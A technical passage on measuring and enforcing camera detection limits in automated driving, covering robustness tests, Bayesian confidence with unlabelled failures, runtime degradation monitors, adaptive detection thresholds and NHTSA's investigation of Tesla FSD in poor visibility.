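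DeepAugment shows the same pattern in real results. It improved scores on both groups of ImageNet-C corruptions but worsened the score for obstruction. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) made artificial weather and lighting steadily more intense until a detector's result changed, then averaged the intensity of the first failure over many images. Faster R-CNN reached 71.9% of the maximum intensity on average, while versions of YOLO reached about 43%. Training on artificial conditions could improve these results, but the gains shrank with more training, and too much made the detectors less robust again.

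That average can also rise when the detector gets worse on some images. If one image's first failure moves from 40% to 70% intensity and another's moves from 40% to 20%, the average rises from 40% to 45%, but the detector now fails on the second image in much milder weather. Developers should replay the same recordings through both versions and inspect every approach that the old version passed and the new one fails.

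| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Replay all approaches, including combined degradations; refit the model; recount misses and false alarms; test on reserved approaches |
| New confidence threshold | Replay and refit; recount misses and false alarms |
| New camera or exposure software | Record new approaches, then repeat the analysis |
| New region or season | Check how often each condition occurs, and test any that are new |
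| Different brakes or top speed | Recalculate the floor, then compare the existing model with it |

Replaying old recordings won't reveal a weakness that retraining introduced in conditions the recordings don't contain. Some new track runs at the edges of the operating domain are therefore worth the cost after a major retraining.

Salako and Muhammad restrict their reliability results from operating experience to the period between significant software updates, which include further training and changed decision thresholds. The same restriction applies if the operating environment changes. Related methods can carry over some evidence from an earlier version, but some assume that the update was an improvement, which the example above shows can be false in heavy rain.

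### When the records don't say what kind of failure occurred

In an August 2026 study, Salako and Muhammad examine how much confidence an assessor can claim when the operating records lack detail. Their example is a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous action (a false negative), but a record may show only that it failed.

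The calculation rests on four main assumptions:

- Each decision is an independent trial with the same failure probabilities.
- All the decisions come from one set of conditions, such as dry urban roads by day at 10 to 15 m/s, and one software version.
- Reviewers have correctly judged whether each decision was right. This is difficult after an intervention, because a safe outcome doesn't prove that the car needed to brake, so they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.
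- Before seeing the records, the assessor has a stated confidence *a* that the total failure rate meets an engineering target, and believes that the rate can't fall below some minimum.

Let *P* be the probability of a false positive and *Q* that of a false negative. If the records show *k*₁ false positives and *k*₂ false negatives in *n* decisions, their likelihood is

*L* = *P*^*k*₁ × *Q*^*k*₂ × (1 − *P* − *Q*)^(*n* − *k*₁ − *k*₂)

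If they show only a total of *k* failures, it is

*L* = (*P* + *Q*)^*k* × (1 − *P* − *Q*)^(*n* − *k*)

Conservative Bayesian inference then gives the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs:

confidence = *aL*good / [*aL*good + (1 − *a*)*L*bad]

Here *L*good is the smallest likelihood among failure rates that meet the engineering target, and *L*bad is the largest among rates that exceed the acceptable limit.

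If there are no failures, both likelihoods are the same and the missing detail makes no difference, but it matters after a single failure. In the earlier camera example, confidence reached 95% after 830 successes and fell when the camera then detected a car too late. In this version of the example, the limit of 1 in 1,000 covers late detections and false alarms together.

| What the assessor uses | Confidence after the failure | Further successes needed for 95% |
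|---|---|---|
| Failure of unknown type, total rate at least 1 in 100,000 | 17% | about 4,600 |
| Late detection, each type's rate at least 1 in 200,000 | 9% | about 5,900 |
| Late detection, total rate at least 1 in 100,000 | 0 | No number is enough |

The last row follows from a gap in the assessor's beliefs. A minimum for the total rate doesn't rule out that every good camera fails only through false alarms. If so, a late detection proves that this camera isn't a good one, however many successes follow. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure never reaches this conclusion, and so is more confident with the less detailed record.

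The gap can be far larger at the reliability levels in the study. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, an assessor who knows the type and has a minimum rate for each needs about 10 trillion further successes, roughly a thousand times as many as the calculation without types requires. Salako and Muhammad describe these reliability targets as illustrative and don't derive them from a rate of harm for the whole car.

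The best remedy is to record the type of each failure and justify a minimum rate for each type, for instance from tests of comparable systems. If the types are unknown, the assessor can calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest. Two unlabelled failures, for example, could be two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each.

The study covers missing labels but not wrong ones. In the camera example, if a reviewer mistakenly logged the late detection as a success, the assessor would still claim at least 95% confidence, although the correct record supports at most 9%.

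## Enforcing the floor while the machine is running

Track tests show the conditions in which a camera falls below its floor. On the road, the car has to detect those conditions by itself, early enough to act. This requires a runtime monitor and a planned response.

### From a rain reading to a lower speed

The car repeats four steps as it drives:

1. Estimate the degradation in the unit that the response model uses, such as mm/h of rain or the share of the lens covered in dirt.
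2. Use the response model to predict the detection distance, with its allowance for uncertainty.
3. Compare the prediction with the floor for the current speed and road surface.
4. If the prediction is too short, slow down, switch sensors, hand over to the driver or stop.

Under the wet-road limits calculated earlier, the car should slow to 12 m/s when rain starts and to 8 m/s when the rain exceeds 8.9 mm/h. Above 20 mm/h, the heaviest rain tested, the car has to hand over control or stop.

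The rain reading also has some error. If its standard deviation is 1 mm/h, the car should slow down at a reading of about 7.2 mm/h to be 95% sure that the true rate is below 8.9 mm/h. It should speed up again only after the reading has stayed well below the limit for a while, or it will keep changing speed in a steady shower.

Slowing down helps only while the detector still works at some distance. If mud blinds the camera completely, the car can rely on its lidar and radar, but then it has to change its voting rule. If braking still requires a detection from both, the system fails in about 5 encounters in 1,000, as calculated earlier. If a detection from either is enough, the system fails only when both miss, which happens in 6 encounters in a million if the misses are independent. However, every false alarm from either sensor then brakes the car.

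Handing over control requires a driver who is awake and has time to react. The car can stop without the driver's help, but if it stops in its lane, the next vehicle has to detect a stationary car.

### How early an alarm has to come

Suppose the camera no longer detects the stationary car, and the approaching car is doing 17 m/s on a dry road. To prevent the collision, braking has to follow an alarm that comes at least

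*T* + *v*/2*a*

before the moment of impact at constant speed. Here *T* is the time from the alarm until the brakes act, and *v*/2*a* is 1.2 s at a deceleration of 7 m/s². The table shows the impact speed for three assumed values of *T*.

| Alarm before impact | Car brakes itself (0.5 s) | Alert driver (1.5 s) | Distracted driver (3 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 47 km/h | 61 km/h | 61 km/h |
| 2 s | Stops in time | 47 km/h | 61 km/h |
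| 3 s | Stops in time | Stops in time | 61 km/h |
| 4 s | Stops in time | Stops in time | 26 km/h |
| 5 s | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |

An alarm 1 s before impact helps neither driver, because the car hits the obstacle at the full 61 km/h before either one brakes. A log would still include the warning, so developers should record how early each alarm came as well as whether it came.

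The monitor also needs time to recognise the problem. If low sun blinds the camera when the stationary car is 60 m away, the approaching car covers that distance in 3.5 s. An alert driver needs 2.7 s, which leaves the monitor 0.8 s, or about eight images at 10 a second. A distracted driver needs 4.2 s and can't stop in time even if the alarm is instant. The car should therefore start slowing by itself as soon as it detects the glare, whether or not it has found an obstacle.

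Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, describe a similar case at 40 km/h. Their car's tracking software drops a stopped car after failing to detect it in nine images in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 10 images a second, the 14 misses take 1.4 s. An alert driver who needs 1.5 s to react would be too late even if the alarm sounded at the first miss.

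If the monitor reacted to every bad image, false alarms would interrupt the drive too often. At 10 images a second, it checks 36,000 images an hour, so a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 would cause three or four interruptions an hour. Waiting for five bad images in a row would remove most of these interruptions, but it would delay a real alarm by 0.4 s, in which time the car travels 7 m. Slow degradation is easier to handle. Dirt usually builds up over hours or days, so the monitor can average thousands of images before the car prompts someone to clean the lens.

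### What each kind of monitor misses

| What it monitors | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Darkness, blur or glare across the picture | A small patch of mud over the obstacle, or a clear image that the model misreads |
| Sensor signals | Reflections from rain and fog, lost laser points | Mistakes by the trained model |
| Model uncertainty | Doubtful detections | Confident mistakes, and objects the model never reported |
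| Disagreement between sensors | A fault in one sensor | A cause that affects all of them, such as fog |

Simple measures of image quality can improve even as the view gets worse. In the indoor rain and fog tests described earlier, Sezgin and colleagues found the highest image contrast in daytime fog, although the fog badly reduced their detector's confidence at all but short distances. A low-contrast alarm would not have gone off. Sharpness did fall in fog, so a monitor needs several measures.

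Their lidar signals had the same problem. Average signal strength was highest in fog, because droplets close to the sensor reflected the laser. The number of laser points on the ground was a better indicator, falling from about 14,000 in dry air to 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog. Their monitor combines such measurements through adjustable rules and rates each sensor as good, moderate or poor, with a separate rating for every 2 m of distance for radar and lidar. A developer would still have to find out which rating corresponds to the floor.

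The fog tests also show the limits of comparing sensors. With visibility of about 8 m, the camera and lidar data both deteriorated, while the radar still returned many points from the test vehicle. If a car had only a camera and a lidar, both might miss the same obstacle, and the monitor would treat their agreement as evidence that both were working.

Uncertainty measures have trouble catching missed objects because they usually describe the boxes a detector reports, and a missed car has no box. Some methods run several versions of a model on the same image and compare their outputs, which reveals a miss if at least one version finds the car. But all the versions may miss it if they were trained on the same clean images.

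A monitor can also predict misses from the operating conditions. Salvi and colleagues trained one that uses human-readable rules, with the weather, road type, time of day and simple image measurements as inputs. They compared it with three standard classifiers and a monitor that raised alarms at random. The table converts their results for missed cars that would lead to a crash.

| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Images with a needless alarm |
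|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Readable rules (the proposed monitor) | 0% | 3% |

A monitor that raises alarms at random on 40% of images will catch about 40% of the misses. By that standard, none of these monitors clearly beat chance. The neural network caught the most misses, but it would have interrupted the car on three-quarters of the images. Salvi and colleagues claim in their abstract that the proposed monitor increased safety more than the others while keeping the system available, but the figures for dangerous misses support only the claim about availability. They argue that little safety remained to gain because they had already excluded the worst conditions. The percentages are rough because the test had only about 9 to 13 dangerous misses, and that number varies between monitors although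 the images should be the same.

### A detector that lowers its threshold

A fail-degraded system keeps working with reduced performance instead of shutting down. In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at the German Aerospace Center to detect pedestrians. When image quality is poor, their system accepts less certain detections, because they consider missing a pedestrian worse than braking for one who isn't there.

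The system measures 12 properties of each image, including brightness, contrast, sharpness, noise, and the shares of very bright and very dark pixels. A small neural network called a normalizing flow has learned how these properties vary in 100,000 American road images. It gives each new image a score *L*, which is high if the image's properties are common in that collection. The detector's confidence threshold is then

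threshold = ½ tanh(0.15(*L* − 33)) + ½, but never above 0.7

An image with a score of 33 gets a threshold of 0.5. The threshold falls to 0.18 at a score of 28 and to 0.05 at 23, so the detector reports almost anything that might be a pedestrian.

In a test on only five images, the score fell for all six kinds of simulated damage: darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a faulty shutter. The researchers then compared the adjusted threshold with a fixed one of 0.7 in two detectors. The percentages are averages over images.

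| Detector and threshold | Pedestrians found | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, fixed | 42.8% | 99.6% |
| YOLOv11, adjusted | 47.4% | 98.4% |
| DETR, fixed | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| DETR, adjusted | 62.7% | 34.9% |

With YOLOv11, the method found more pedestrians in 377 images and made the detections less accurate in only 25. This seems a good trade, although YOLOv11 still missed more than half the pedestrians. Part of the gain may be unrelated to image quality. The midpoint of 33 is near the median score of the training images, so about half of ordinary images get a threshold below 0.5. A lower fixed threshold would also have found more pedestrians, so the comparison should have included one.

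The score measures an image's familiarity, which isn't quite the same as its quality. Some European road images scored much lower than the American ones, and simulated images scored lower still. A car with a new type of camera could therefore get low scores even in clear weather. Like the measure of visual change in the human-vision tests, the score describes the whole image, so a small patch of mud can go undetected. Kees and colleagues leave local image quality to future work.

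Developers who lower the threshold still need a floor at which the car stops using the camera. Without one, the detector would always report a pedestrian when the image is completely ruined, and the car would never drive. Developers also have to refit the response model, as they do after any other change of threshold.

### What the perception team should pass on

The people who build a detector rarely write the software that slows the car, so the two groups have to agree on what information the detector will provide. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* describes how a German research project with about 40 partner institutions did this for Level 4 vehicles, which drive without human supervision.

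Safety engineers start from hazards and ask what information the car needs about its own performance. Specialists in each function start from known faults, such as direct sunlight, a plastic bag over the lens or an overheating sensor. Coordinators collect both groups' proposed indicators in one log, remove duplicates, and make sure every entry has a description, a unit and a range of possible values. They also recommend adding each indicator's uncertainty. System architects then check whether the car's computers and networks can deliver each indicator in time. If they can't, the car has to drive without it.

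A log for the stationary car might contain these entries. The heartbeat, impairment flag and temperature come from the project's examples, and the other two follow from the response model.

| Indicator | Unit or values | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Milliseconds since the last message | Shows that the perception computer is still running |
| Camera impaired | Yes or no | Triggers the switch to other sensors |
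| Camera temperature | °C | Warns of overheating before images get worse |
| Lens covered in dirt | 0 to 100%, with error | Feeds the response model |
| Distance that 99% of detections exceed | Metres, with 95% confidence | Sets the maximum speed |

The last entry is the most useful to the team that controls speed, because they can compare it directly with a stopping distance. They could conclude little from a detector's confidence of 0.6 without the detector team's knowledge. The heartbeat needs separate hardware, since a failed computer can't report its failure.

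The project found that detector specialists often saw these requests as extra work until someone explained who needed the information. It also found no straightforward way to use the indicators to decide how the car should react, such as how much it should slow down. A response model and a floor can provide a way to do this for speed, though not for every decision the car makes.

### The US investigation of Tesla

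Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether FSD detects when sun glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, and adds software to detect degraded visibility |
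| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash with FSD in use |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the degradation software |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 numbered requests for information |

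NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first stage and lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD didn't recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

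Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that its update, if installed at the time, might have affected three of them. Tesla didn't claim that the update would have prevented those three, and its analysis didn't link the other six to the update. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It was also looking at six more recent incidents.

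Tesla's general position is that the driver remains responsible. Tesla says drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters. An earlier NHTSA letter confirms that Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver at all times. Transport Topics reported that Tesla didn't immediately comment on the March upgrade when Bloomberg asked.

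This position matters for deciding fault, because an attentive driver may see a car that the camera has lost. It doesn't settle whether the warning works. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raises the possibility that drivers didn't know the conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities. NHTSA also asks Tesla to justify public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and requests information about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If drivers take a second longer to react to the new alert, the system has to issue it a second earlier.

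| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Nine crashes in reduced visibility involved FSD | Based on required crash reports and media reports |
| The software failed to detect the conditions or warned too late | NHTSA's preliminary finding from its crash reviews |
| This is a safety defect | Alleged; NHTSA has not reached a decision in the published documents |
| The update might have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's own analysis |
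| Other crashes went unreported | NHTSA thinks this possible, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling |
| Radar would have prevented the crashes | Not established |

Tesla had given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title alone proves nothing about these crashes, but the July letter asks for the tests and discussions behind the document, which may help clarify the radar question.

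Much of what NHTSA requests in the letter is information needed for a performance floor. It wants the maximum detection distance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and the time from when an obscured area first comes into view until the software recognises it. It also asks how long the system then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. NHTSA also asks whether changes that reduced false braking caused more missed detections. It could use monthly mileage to turn the crash count into a rate, but it would also need to know how much of that driving took place in poor visibility.

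Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, moved the deadline for eight answers, including the details of each crash, to 23 September. The requests about detection distances and alert times kept the August date. The documents up to that memo contain no recall or finding of a defect. Electrek (2026) explains that an engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

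### Revising the limit from field data

Crash reports are too rare and arrive too late to be the main check on a floor. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports were about crashes that had happened several months earlier or more (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Developers should instead record ordinary encounters, including the conditions, the predicted and actual detection distances, and the time of any alarm.

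To find complete misses, developers can start from moments when the driver braked, another sensor detected an obstacle, or the camera detected one very late. They can then search the earlier images for the point at which the camera should have detected the obstacle. They also need a random sample of recordings, because recordings saved only after an alarm leave out everything the monitor missed.

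Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 400 hours a year, meet a partly blocked lane every 50 hours, and spend 5% of their time in rain of about 5 mm/h. They would record about 400 such encounters in that rain each year. If the response model's 99% figure is right, about four detections should come too late. Twelve or more late detections would be strong evidence against the figure, because chance would produce that many in only about one year in 1,000. The developers should then lower the rain limit at once, look for the cause, and refit the model.

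The floor should change only if the figures used to set it change. If the fleet meets a partly blocked lane every 25 hours instead of every 50, the same risk budget allows the car to fail in only 1 in 4 million encounters instead of 1 in 2 million. If worn tyres reduce braking more than expected, the required distance grows.

The monitor can learn from the same recordings. Salvi and colleagues' version predicts the result for each new image before learning from it, so its running accuracy always comes from images it hadn't yet learned from. But a monitor that keeps changing needs the same version control and retesting as a retrained detector.

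Enforcement also restricts what developers can learn from the fleet. Once cars slow to 12 m/s whenever it rains, they stop collecting data on driving in rain at 17 m/s. Developers can use the cars' recordings to discover that a limit is too lax, but they need new track tests beyond the limit to find out whether it is too strict.
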